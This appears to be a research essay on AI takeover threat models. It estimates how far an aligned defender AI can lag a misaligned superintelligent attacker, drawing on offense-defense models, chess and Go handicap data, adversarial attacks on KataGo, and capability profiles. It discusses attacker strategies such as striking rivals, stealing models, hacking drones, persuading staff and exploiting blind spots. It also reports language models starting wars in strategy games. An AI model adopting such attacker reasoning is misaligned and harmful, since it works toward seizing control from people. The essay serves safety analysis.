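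Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are fairly pessimistic about the follower. They argue provisionally that defense probably takes longer than attack and that the lag is probably longer than the attack time. Their argument about defense comes from computer security. If each side has the resources to find only one flaw, they will probably find different ones, and the defender will leave the attacker's flaw unpatched. The balance may shift toward defense once the defender has the resources to find nearly all the flaws.

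### Slowing both sides down

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest limiting the resources that AIs can use. In their example, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defense takes 50 and the lag is 51. The defender needs 101 units in total, so it loses by one. If scarcer resources make both attack and defense take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 and the defender needs 75 + 51 = 126, so it survives. The tolerable lag grows from 50 to 75.

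This works only if the lag stays the same. If scarce resources also made the defender take 50% longer to catch up, it would need 151.5 and lose again, because slowing everything by the same factor never changes the winner. People would therefore have to slow attacks without slowing the defender's development.

In the same example, if faster AI halves both the attack time and the defense time, the tolerable lag falls from 50 to 25. A defender that stays the same number of months behind could therefore become unsafe even if attack never became easier relative to defense.

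### Attackers that weigh the odds

In the basic model, the attacker always strikes as soon as it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also consider an attacker that compares the expected value of attacking with that of leaving the defender alone. The tolerable lag can be larger against this kind of attacker. In the example with a 0.3% chance, a defender that wanted 90% safety could be only 21 behind an attacker that always struck. An attacker that wanted 90% confidence wouldn't strike until the average lag exceeded about 33.

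Deterrence of this kind works only if the attacker loses something when it fails, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest making failure worse for it, for example through lost trade. They also suggest designing AIs that care little about the distant future, so that they gain less from eliminating rivals. But the attacker itself would have to be designed this way, and its developers have already failed to give it the goals they wanted.

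Uncertainty about who is ahead should also raise the tolerable lag. Suppose an AI thinks it is equally likely to be six months ahead of its rival or six months behind. If attacks take four months and defenses take one, it can win only if it is ahead, so its chance of winning is at most 50%. If it is behind, its rival may destroy it while it prepares to attack. Keeping an AI this uncertain could be difficult, since developers advertise their test results and a capable attacker might break into its rivals' computers to find out who is ahead.

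Letting the lagging defender strike first makes little difference in the model. Its attack succeeds only if the lag time plus its attack time is less than the time the leader needs to defend itself, and the leader may strike before then. However, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that states that are behind will consider sabotage and military strikes. They already have the weapons, so they wouldn't have to wait for their AI to catch up. If sabotage lengthens the leader's attack time by a month, the tolerable lag also grows by a month.

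*Against racing to AGI* also argues that current cybersecurity can't stop states from stealing AI models, so a follower could catch up quickly by stealing one. Theft would help an aligned defender less than an ordinary rival, because a stolen copy of a misaligned AI would still be misaligned.

### Several defenders

If there are several defenders, an attacker that wants sole control has to divide its resources and strike each defender before that defender is ready. With an attack time of 100 and a defense time of 50, the tolerable lag is 50. If facing two defenders made each attack take twice as long, the attack time would rise to 200 and the tolerable lag to 150. Defenders with different weaknesses would slow the attacker further, since a method that worked on one might fail on another.

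But people benefit only if one of the survivors is aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AGI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If those chances were independent, a group of ten would include at least one aligned AGI about 65% of the time. The others might fight the attacker or join it. Having more developers also makes it harder to agree not to build such systems.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) tested language models in games where they could attack each other. Wars were more common in games with more players, and 51 of the 65 wars in those games had more than one attacker. When the models knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. These were short games between ordinary language models, so they are weak evidence about superintelligences, but they are some evidence against assuming that an extra AI will focus mostly on defending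 itself.

### Defenses that wear out

The model has one round, and a finished defense lasts forever. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say the idea came from cybersecurity. They doubt that the model fits a conflict between AGI and people, because such a conflict would be more like a conventional war and people have no obvious takeoff time or lag time. This limits how far the model applies to a defender that includes human institutions as well as an AI.

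*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* gives another reason to doubt that any defense would be permanent. Each new generation of AI could discover technologies that change the offense-defense balance, perhaps within months. Navies went through slower versions of this when they adopted ironclad ships to counter cannons and convoys to counter submarines.

If each generation makes new attacks possible, the defender has to respond in time in every generation, so its tolerable lag is the smallest value that AT − DT ever takes. Suppose attack time starts at 100 days and defense time at 50, and both fall by 25% with each generation. AT − DT is 50 days in the first generation, 37.5 in the second and about 28 in the third. A defender that stays 30 days behind survives the first two generations and loses in the third.

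The defender also has to build defenses as fast as new attacks become possible. Suppose a new kind of attack becomes possible every four months and takes 18 months to carry out, while each defense takes six months and the defender can build only one at a time. Even with no lag, the defender finishes the first defense 12 months early, but this margin shrinks by two months with each later defense and reaches zero at the seventh. Building several defenses at once would solve this, which is one way greater resources can make up for slower work.

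*When to Invest in Security?* (2017) studies when a defender should reset its defenses. It uses an older idea called time-based security, in which a barrier only has to hold for longer than the defender takes to detect an intruder and react. The time it holds is called the protection time. In the paper's example of a hijacked plane, this is how long it took to seize the plane and reach Geneva. A weaker defender could use breakable barriers to gain time, but it would have to keep replacing them.

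### Whether the two sides could make a deal

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also assume that the AIs can't avoid war by bargaining. Like Mohseni, they doubt the stronger side would keep its promises. If the two sides could make a binding deal, the defender might survive a lag much longer than AT − DT.

In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2026) applied a bargaining model of war to conflicts between AI and people. He argued that bargaining is especially likely to fail in these conflicts, partly because people have trouble measuring what AI systems can do and because sudden jumps in capability make promises hard to keep.

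The two papers give opposite advice about information. Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better, so that both sides can predict more accurately who would win. The earlier draft recommends giving AIs less information about their rivals, so that the AIs are less confident of winning. According to its footnotes, better information helps prevent war only if the two sides can make a deal and keep it. So whether a defender should reveal how far it lags depends on whether it and the attacker can make such a deal.

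### When the defender is slower

So far, both sides have had the same takeoff time, and each task has taken the same time whichever side did it. The alignment tax could make the defender slower at both. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving each AGI its own durations, which changes the formula to

$$LT_{max} = (AT_A - DT_D) + (TT_A - TT_D)$$

where A stands for the attacker and D for the defender. Suppose an attack takes ten months and a defense takes four, so the tolerable lag is six months. If alignment adds three months to the defender's takeoff, the tolerable lag is three months. If it also makes defensive work take 50% longer, only one month is left. (A lag measured between finished systems already includes the longer takeoff, so it shouldn't be subtracted again.)

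Simulations in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) suggest how much slower a less intelligent system might be at research. When the remaining research was easy, a superintelligent agent took 12 steps and was 1.8 times as fast as a regular one, so the regular agent needed about 22 steps. When the research involved many unproductive hypotheses, the superintelligent agent took 13 steps and was 7.5 times as fast, so the regular agent needed about 98.

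If attack and defense were equally difficult and the defender worked at the regular agent's speed, the defender would need a head start of about ten steps in the easy case and 85 in the hard one. A defender only months behind would presumably be faster than the regular agent. The simulations also suggest that physical experiments set a minimum attack time. Defenders could use that time only if they needed fewer experiments than the attacker or had already done theirs.

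### Starting before the attacker exists

People don't have to wait for an aligned AGI to begin building defenses. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend that developers find and fix flaws in their systems beforehand, which shortens the defense time. If people prepare for H days and each day saves the defender's AI s days of work, the tolerable lag becomes

$$LT_{max} = AT - DT + sH$$

In the example where the defender lost by one day, the attack took 100 days, the defense took 50 and the lag was 51. If people work as fast as the AI (s = 1), a head start of more than one day would save the defender. If they work at a tenth of the AI's speed, they need more than ten days. Once people have finished the entire defense, the defender's lag no longer matters in the basic model.

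The value of s depends on the kind of work. A year of human programming might save a superintelligence only a few hours. But if a vaccine trial takes six months no matter who runs it, completing it in advance saves the full six months. The same goes for installing air filters or building a factory, if faster thinking wouldn't speed up the work much. People should therefore begin with the parts of a defense that AI can't speed up, even if a future AI could design those parts better.

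Preparation can also lengthen the attack time. If guarding the materials an attacker needs delays the attack by a month, the tolerable lag grows by a month, just as it does when preparation shortens the defense time by a month.

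## Evidence from chess and Go

Nobody can measure how AI systems would fare in a war, but people have played over a million games against chess programs that start with a handicap. The results show how large an advantage a much weaker player needs to break even.

### Equal starts

Under the Elo formula, a badly outmatched player has almost no chance of winning an even game. The blogger titotal calculated in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* that an amateur rated about 1100 has about a 1 in 500 chance against a master rated 2200, 1 in 24,000 against Magnus Carlsen (2853), and 1 in 1.3 million against the chess program Stockfish 14 (about 3549).

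These estimates are crude for very large gaps, as titotal warns. Two players would need to play hundreds of thousands of games to confirm a chance of 1 in 24,000, so the formula instead compares them through players of intermediate strength. If A has 10 to 1 odds against B, and B has 10 to 1 odds against C, the formula gives A 100 to 1 odds against C. It also ignores freak events. An amateur who beat Stockfish would probably have stumbled on a bug, titotal thinks. If that happened once in 10,000 games, the true chance would be 130 times what the formula predicts, but still far too small for a defender to rely on.

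### Draws

A defender that only has to avoid losing can do much better than its expected score suggests. In the 2021 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero by 53 points to 47. Stockfish won 14 games and Leela won eight, but the other 78 were draws, so the weaker program avoided defeat in 86% of the games.

The gap between these programs was only about 20 Elo points. Gaps in other finals were also modest. In *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, Blass (2026) lists six finals that Leela lost while scoring between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100. The 2026 final ended 59–41, which corresponds to a gap of about 63 Elo points.

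Draws in chess become more common as players improve. Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all 12 classical games of their 2018 world championship match. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. If so, a player close enough to perfection can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's formula, by contrast, draws become rarer as both sides grow stronger. A lagging defender would be much safer in a contest like chess, but nobody knows whether a struggle for control of the world has a strategy that guarantees a draw.

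People rarely draw against the best programs from an equal start. When they do, they often use a fortress, a position in which the weaker side blocks every way in and waits. Lichess's *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* describes a match in which Tang, a grandmaster, lost every game before the final phase, which consisted of eight one-minute games. He drew three of those, all with fortresses.

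### An extra queen

Chess players have long evened out differences in skill by giving odds, where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. In titotal's experiment, Stockfish at full strength gave odds to titotal.

When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. The win rate fell to about half when Stockfish was missing two bishops, and to only about 2% when it was missing a rook. With the rook missing, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to win. Stockfish won easily when it was missing only a knight.

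The winning method was to exchange pieces. By the usual count, a full set of pieces is worth 39 points, and Stockfish without its queen had 30. Once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, the count was 27 to 18, which raised titotal's advantage from 30% to 50%. Stockfish also had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

A rook is worth almost as much as two bishops by this count, but it starts in a corner and usually comes into play late. During the opening, titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and often lost most of the advantage before the extra rook could help. Similarly, a defender's factories and reserves could be no help if the attacker struck before the defender could use them.

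titotal concluded from the experiment that some resource advantage will always be too large for intelligence to overcome. In chess this must be true at the extreme, since anyone who knows the basic checkmates can beat a lone king. But Stockfish was a poor test of how large the advantage has to be. It looks for the best move against an opponent who makes no mistakes. Such an opponent would beat a side without its queen whatever that side played, so its search gives little preference to moves that would confuse an amateur.

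### Programs that play for mistakes

Volunteers have since adapted Leela to give odds. At first they used a setting called contempt, which makes the program assume that its opponent is the weaker player. Three months after the first games, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put its strength without a knight at about 2630 in rapid games and 2700 in blitz, on the rating scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. Both are well above the 2500 usually required of a grandmaster. Against grandmasters rated around 2500, the knight-odds bot won 24 games, lost five and drew two.

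According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the project relied on contempt for its first year, then adopted neural networks trained for particular handicaps, which proved much stronger. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes matches before and after the change against two grandmasters with almost identical ratings. In March 2024, David Navara beat the old version at knight odds with six wins, two losses and two draws. In December, Awonder Liang won one game against the new version, lost six and drew seven. The two scores imply an improvement of about 280 Elo points, though 24 games are too few for a precise figure.

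According to a commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, Leela trained against networks that imitate human play, so it could learn which positions people misjudge. The post notes that Leela learned the mistakes of people in general. It could in principle also study one player's past games and become even harder for that player to beat.

An ordinary search looks for the opponent's best reply to each candidate move, so the longer it runs, the more often it finds the flaws in the program's own traps and rejects them. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) later improved the program by freezing the opponent's replies after a small amount of search, while still searching the program's own moves in depth. The table shows how often each method won without a queen against a fixed opponent.

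| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, the program did worse when it searched 20,000 positions than when it searched 800, because it chose moves to counter a much better opponent than the one it faced. If we treat the percentages as expected scores, Joshi's method added about 450 Elo points at 20,000 positions. Against people online, it added about 150.

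Ratings from ordinary games don't measure this ability. Testing an AI against expert opponents could similarly underestimate how well it would do against weaker opponents it had studied. Estimates based on such tests would then overstate the lag a defender can tolerate.

By 2025, even the best players in the world were losing to Leela bots at knight odds in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the bots, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that Hikaru Nakamura lost one match 14–2 with an extra knight and another 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. Kaufman also wrote in the discussion that includes Ansari's *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* that nine leading grandmasters had played about 180 fast games at knight odds, drawing about 15% and winning none.

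### The handicap that offsets each level of skill

Slower games are a fairer test of whether people understand how to use an extra piece. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, published in December 2025, describes an event where the human players competed for prize money and each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played 31 games without one of its rooks, winning 18, drawing eight and losing five. Against opponents with an average rating of 2166, that score gave it a performance rating of 2321. Leela played up to 12 games at once, at blitz speed.

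In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to beat a bot that gives up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86% in the first 300 games, after which Kaufman gave players an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, who is rated over 2700 in blitz, won the prize by beating the bot 20–14. A second challenge, with two knights missing, began that month, and Kaufman expected only a player of similar strength could win it.

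The table combines the project's estimates of the FIDE rating a person needs to score 50%. A dash means there is no good estimate.

| Leela starts without | Blitz | Classical |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | Above the best players tested | 2600 |
| A rook | 2900 | 2400 |
| A queen, while the opponent lacks a knight | 2580 | – |
| Two knights | – | 2000 |
| A queen | 2350 | – |

At queen odds in blitz, a person therefore needs to be almost as strong as an international master, the title below grandmaster. The two-knights figure is the project's guess, because the Jerusalem event included only five such games and three were against young players whose ratings were probably too low. In a separate test, *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* (Kaufman, 2025) reports 22 games that Leela played without two knights or bishops against players rated around 2400 or higher on the website Lichess. Leela won 19 and drew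 three.

Results from casual online games probably make Leela look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning move on to a harder handicap, while those who keep losing stay at the same one and try again. People also tend to copy Leela's fast pace and then make more mistakes. A commenter adds that players may resign too readily, since the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch.

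An extra piece is also worth more to a better player. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimated that an extra knight is worth 600 rating points to an 1800 player, enough to break even with a 2400 player, but only 400 points to a 1400 player and 200 to a 900 player. For an average eight-year-old, he put it at perhaps 50 points, because children often lose a piece by accident.

If other resources work the same way, a more capable defender would gain more from the same armies and data centers. Improving the defender would then both narrow the gap in skill and make its resources more useful.

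### Small advantages in material, large differences in skill

These results also give a rough value of m, the exponent in the ratio form that measures how strongly an advantage affects the odds of winning. A full-strength program is perhaps 950 Elo points above a 2600 grandmaster, which gives it odds of about 240 to 1 from an equal start. In a classical game, removing one of the program's knights is enough to cancel those odds. The grandmaster then has 39 points of material against 36, an advantage of 8%. m must be about 70 for an 8% advantage to multiply the odds by 240.

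The estimate is rough because it applies the Elo formula to a very large rating gap and uses a program rating that doesn't come from games against people. Still, it is far above the exponents of about 0.55 to 1.3 that Neumann and Gros found for computing power in board games. With an exponent of 1, an 8% advantage in computing power would be worth about 14 Elo points, compared with 950 for the knight.

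The lag a defender can tolerate depends heavily on what kind of advantage it has. If its resources work like extra chess pieces, a small surplus could make up for a very large lag, but if they work like extra computing power, even a tenfold surplus might be worth only a few hundred rating points.

### Time to think

Leela usually moves within a second or two, so a longer game mainly gives the person more time to think. At rook odds, its performance rating was about 2909 in blitz against top grandmasters and 2321 in Jerusalem, a difference of almost 600 points. In a 60-move game, each player would have five minutes at the blitz time limit of three minutes plus two seconds a move, and two hours at the Jerusalem limit. Each doubling of the person's thinking time therefore lowered Leela's rating by about 130 points.

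Time matters even more in the fastest games. In April 2025, Kaufman estimated the queen-odds bot's rating at about 2850 when players have one minute for the whole game, 2350 with three minutes plus two seconds a move, and 2150 with ten minutes plus five seconds a move. The bot's rating therefore drops by over 200 points per doubling of time between the first two time controls, and again by about 130 between the last two.

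Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, objected that blitz games prove little because people make careless errors at that speed. Kaufman agreed that the bots perform several hundred rating points worse in long games, but thought that a strong grandmaster playing blitz was much like a 2200-rated player with half an hour. A defender's errors matter whether they come from time pressure or lack of skill, so an attacker that could force the defender to act within minutes would gain as much as one that had become several hundred points stronger.

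Leela also seems to play better with more computing time. In January 2025, Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster rated 2473, played eight classical games against it at knight odds. Benjamin won the first two games and drew the third, as Kaufman reported in the discussion *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025). The organizers then let Leela search 30,000 positions per move instead of 20,000, and it won one of the remaining five games and drew four, though the improvement could have been chance.

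### How people hold on

People who beat the bots usually simplify the position. Ansari recommends exchanging pieces even on slightly unfavorable terms, and giving up the extra queen for less than it is worth if the resulting position is easy to win. Leela avoids exchanges and keeps the position complicated, which gives its opponent more chances to make mistakes.

Simplifying still requires great care. In Jerusalem, nobody won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, measured against Stockfish's moves, and some players lost with 90–92%. Players typically lost their advantage over Leela gradually through small errors, until one serious mistake made the game close.

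Practice helps some people. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* with a blitz rating around 2470 lost the first few games at queen odds, but after about 70 games had won more than half. Xiong also had a losing record on his first day, and said earlier practice against the queen-odds bot had helped him. Others barely improve. Pablo Restrepo, an enthusiast rated a little over 2000 on Lichess, told Kaufman that he had won only twice in 9,089 games against that bot. A defender might be able to rehearse against copies of its own AI, but it would not get a second attempt if it lost the real war.

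Restrepo did better when he played for a draw. In 14 blitz games at rook odds, he drew five and lost nine. In the drawn games he locked the pawns and moved his king back and forth, sometimes for dozens of moves, while Leela searched for a breakthrough. His score of 2.5 out of 14 was much worse than Nakamura's 4.5, but he drew as many games as Nakamura.

However, some of the draws in odds games result partly from how Leela plays. It plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50%, so when it is still behind, it often settles for a draw by repeating moves. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on. An attacker that gained nothing from a draw would have no reason to offer one.

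### Handicap stones in Go

Go has a simpler handicap. Players take turns placing stones on an empty board and try to surround territory. The weaker player may place several stones, usually between two and nine, before the stronger player's first move. Among amateurs, each stone makes up for a difference of about one rank.

In January 2018, the program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-rated player, after giving him a two-stone handicap. By one informal estimate, KataGo, a leading open-source program, can run on an ordinary computer and play an even game against the best players when it gives them three or four stones. That is a large handicap for a professional, and people once thought the best players were much closer than that to perfect play.

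KataGo's training also shows how a weaker side can adapt. In some practice games, one side can search up to eight times as many positions as the other, and both sides have this information. The stronger side learns to steer toward positions where its opponent is likely to make mistakes, while the weaker side learns to prefer simple positions where a shallow search is good enough. Because both sides use the same network, the weaker side also learns to avoid tricks that the stronger side discovers. An aligned defender built from a model similar to the attacker's might similarly share some of the attacker's knowledge.

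### A blind spot in KataGo

A weaker player can also win without a handicap if it finds a specific flaw in its opponent. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, called an adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo by playing against it repeatedly. Their first adversary relied on a technicality in the scoring rules. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind.

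A later version used a cyclic attack. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around some of the adversary's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer save it. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could easily beat the adversary.

People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play. The attack also won some games against other top Go programs that the adversary had never trained against.

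Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried to fix the problem in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They tested a version of KataGo trained on examples of the attack, another trained repeatedly against new adversaries, and a third with a different type of neural network. Some resisted the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries, which won roughly 80–90% of their games. Most of the successful attacks were new variations on the cyclic attack.

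A large lag in general skill therefore doesn't rule out beating a stronger system. But the adversary needed an enormous number of practice games against a copy of its target. A defender could practice this way only if it had a copy of the attacker's model. The model's developer might have one, but a company facing an escaped AI might not. The attacker could also practice against the defender, especially if the defender used a publicly available model. Since the attacker needs only one method that works, unrepaired blind spots in both systems could hurt the defender more than they help it, even if the two were equally capable.

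### Outside the board

The weaker side has several advantages in a game that it would lack in a real conflict. Both players see the whole board and know that the game has started. They also take turns, so a program that runs a thousand times faster still has to wait for its opponent to move. Outside a game, it could act many times before the defender responded. Chess pieces can't change sides, but an attacker might hack a defender's drones or persuade its staff to help. And no player can invent a new piece, so chess and Go provide no evidence about what happens when the stronger side develops technology that the weaker one has never seen.

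The material advantage could also be much larger than in any of these games. In Christiano's example, people have 99 times the resources of a misaligned AI. In chess, the same ratio would set a player with all 39 points of material against an opponent with about 0.4 points, less than a single pawn. No program could win from that position against a competent player. But the comparison assumes that people can use their resources as readily as a player moves a piece, and that they start before the attacker has taken many of those resources.

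## Why a single number can misstate the lag

A chess rating can be a single number because it describes performance at one game. An attempt to take over the world could involve hacking, biology, persuasion and war, and the attacker's lead may differ across these domains. A capability profile lists a system's abilities by domain instead of combining them into one number.

The table shows invented profiles for an attacker and a defender. The scores use the scale of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so six months of progress is about seven points. The table assumes that every domain improves at this pace.

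| Domain | Attacker | Defender | Defender's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software security | 160 | 160 | None |
| Biology | 160 | 156.5 | 3 months |
| Military planning | 160 | 156.5 | 3 months |
| Persuasion | 160 | 139 | 18 months |
| Average | 160 | 153 | 6 months |

The defender is an average of six months behind the misaligned superintelligence across the four domains, but its lag is not six months in any of them. It is level in software security and 18 months behind in persuasion.

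### The case for one number

An average is a good summary if a system that is behind in one domain is usually about as far behind in the others. Scores on AI benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) tend to rise together. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two math tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

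Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. They give each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, and predict the model's score with

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The researchers fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Since the benchmarks overlap, the researchers can compare two models that never took the same test. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, a model's single capability number explained about 81% of the variation in results. It also predicted METR's time horizons well.

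However, much of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, which, as Epoch AI notes, will rank in the same order on almost any test. An attacker and a defender might be only months apart, in which case the differences between domains matter more. If scores follow bell curves, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks will rank two randomly chosen models in opposite orders about 23% of the time. This would happen more often with models of similar overall ability.

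The agreement may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. On four benchmarks, one such sum accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024. Among models released from September 2024 on, when developers began to specialize in reasoning, it accounted for only 64%. The later group had just four models, so the decline is uncertain.

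Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied the same technique to a larger set of benchmarks. The main component accounted for about half of the variation. A second, much weaker component separated models that are good at long tasks on a computer from models that are good at vision and advanced math. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains "Claudiness" in the title.

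The post offers two explanations for the main component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. The post treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced math.

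In a deep world, a developer that falls behind does so in every domain, so one number describes its lag well. In a contingent world, a developer with less money or time could keep up in the domains that defense depends on by neglecting the others.

### The case for a profile

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring AI against a well-educated adult in ten domains taken from research on human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Between the two models, the score for mathematics rose from 40% to 100%, and the score for reasoning about unfamiliar problems rose from zero to 70%. But after more than two years, scores were unchanged in three of the ten domains, which were speed, recalling stored knowledge, and forming new long-term memories (both models scored zero on the last).

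The 30-point gap in the totals depends on giving every domain the same weight. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that the underlying theory doesn't settle the weights or the rule for combining domains, so researchers have to choose both. The gap would be 70 points if only reasoning counted and zero if only memory counted.

Tests in 2026 also found that the gap varied by task. CAISI, a US government center that evaluates AI, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models overall. On a set of hacking challenges, DeepSeek V4 solved 32% of tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71%. On a software engineering benchmark, the scores were 74% and 81%. CAISI uses a scale on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Converted to that scale, these scores put DeepSeek V4 about 290 points behind at hacking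 but only 70 behind at software engineering. Several models score close together on the software engineering benchmark, which may hide part of the gap.

The lag can vary between tasks even within one domain. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested models whose parameters anyone can download. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the simulated attack it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that was not among the best even when it came out.

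Knowing when to say "I don't know" also matters for defense. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on questions they can't answer correctly, and has found large differences even among leading models. A defender that often guesses could bury real warnings under false ones, even if it did well on most other tests.

The same gap in scores can also convert to different numbers of months. Since January 2026, the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight ECI points, or four months, according to Epoch AI. At the long-run pace of 14 points a year, eight points would be about seven months. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing scale measures ability in equal steps. The same is true of each domain in a profile, so a profile can show where the defender is weak but not exactly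 how weak.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

A single rating implies that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. In a cycle, C usually beats A instead, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Intransitive Machines* (2018) observes that three sticks in a circle can't each be longer than the next, but if their lengths vary, each can be longer than the next more often than not.

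For example, suppose die A has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. A beats B in five of the nine equally likely combinations, and B beats C and C beats A just as often. All three dice have the same average, and a rating system would treat them as equal. But a player who sees the opponent's die first can always pick one that is more likely to win.

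If AI systems formed cycles like this, a defender with a low overall rating could still beat the attacker it faced. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) studied how common cycles are in games such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. The researchers created about 1,000 AI players per game, with different depths of search, and included some that tried to lose. After the players had played each other, the researchers picked out the mix of players that no other player could beat on average, set that group aside, and repeated this with the rest. A large group means many players of similar strength beat each other in cycles.

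The groups were largest at intermediate skill and shrank toward both the best and the worst players, forming the spinning-top shape in the title. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in xiangqi (Chinese chess). Czarnecki and colleagues explain that intermediate players have many different styles, each with its own weaknesses, and that style matters less as players improve.

This suggests that a defender hoping to beat a stronger attacker with an unusual style will have fewer opportunities as both sides improve. But the upper tip of the spinning top is close to the best possible play, which may be far above the human level. An attacker could be superhuman at war or politics and still have the kind of weakness that let a much weaker program beat KataGo at Go.

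Czarnecki and colleagues also found an exception, the game Blotto, where the groups kept growing toward the top. In Blotto, two players divide their forces among several battlefields, and the larger force on each battlefield wins it. With nine units each and three battlefields, a player who divides them 5, 3, 1 loses two battlefields to one who divides them 1, 5, 3. In the same way, 1, 5, 3 loses to 3, 1, 5, which loses to 5, 3, 1. An attacker that knows how the defender has divided its forces can therefore win with no advantage in skill or numbers. Protecting several domains at once is more like Blotto than chess, so even a very capable defender may need to keep its plans secret and change them often.

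### Best domain or worst domain

How much a weak domain matters depends on what the attacker needs. Suppose the defender in the first table has a 95% chance of stopping the attacker in software security, 90% in biology, 90% in military planning and 50% in persuasion. The average is 81%, but this isn't the defender's chance of preventing a takeover.

If the results in the four domains are independent and the attacker has to succeed in all of them, its chance is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in 4,000. If they are independent but success in any one domain is enough, the defender has to hold all four. Its chance of doing so is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 38%, so the attacker wins 62% of the time.

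The results may not be independent, since an attacker good enough to win a hard domain might always win the easier ones too. In that case, the attacker's chance is 5% if it needs every domain, which is the defender's failure rate in its best domain, and 50% if it needs only one, which is the failure rate in its worst. However the results are related, the attacker's chance is at most 5% if it needs every domain and at least 50% if it needs only one.

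Before specializing, a defender should therefore find out whether the attacker must win in every domain or only one. If the attacker must win in all of them, the defender can concentrate on one and ignore its lag elsewhere. If one is enough, improving a domain where the defender is already strong barely helps. If results in different domains are independent, perfect software security would reduce the attacker's chance only from 62% to about 60%, while raising the defender's chance in persuasion from 50% to 90% would reduce the attacker's chance to 31%.

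The same applies to resources. Suppose again that the side with more units in a domain wins it, and that the defender has nine units for three domains. If the attacker needs only one domain and the defender spreads its units evenly, the attacker can win with four units in one domain. If the attacker needs all three, the defender can put all nine units into one domain, and the attacker needs at least ten there. If the attacker doesn't know which domain the defender chose, it needs at least ten in each.

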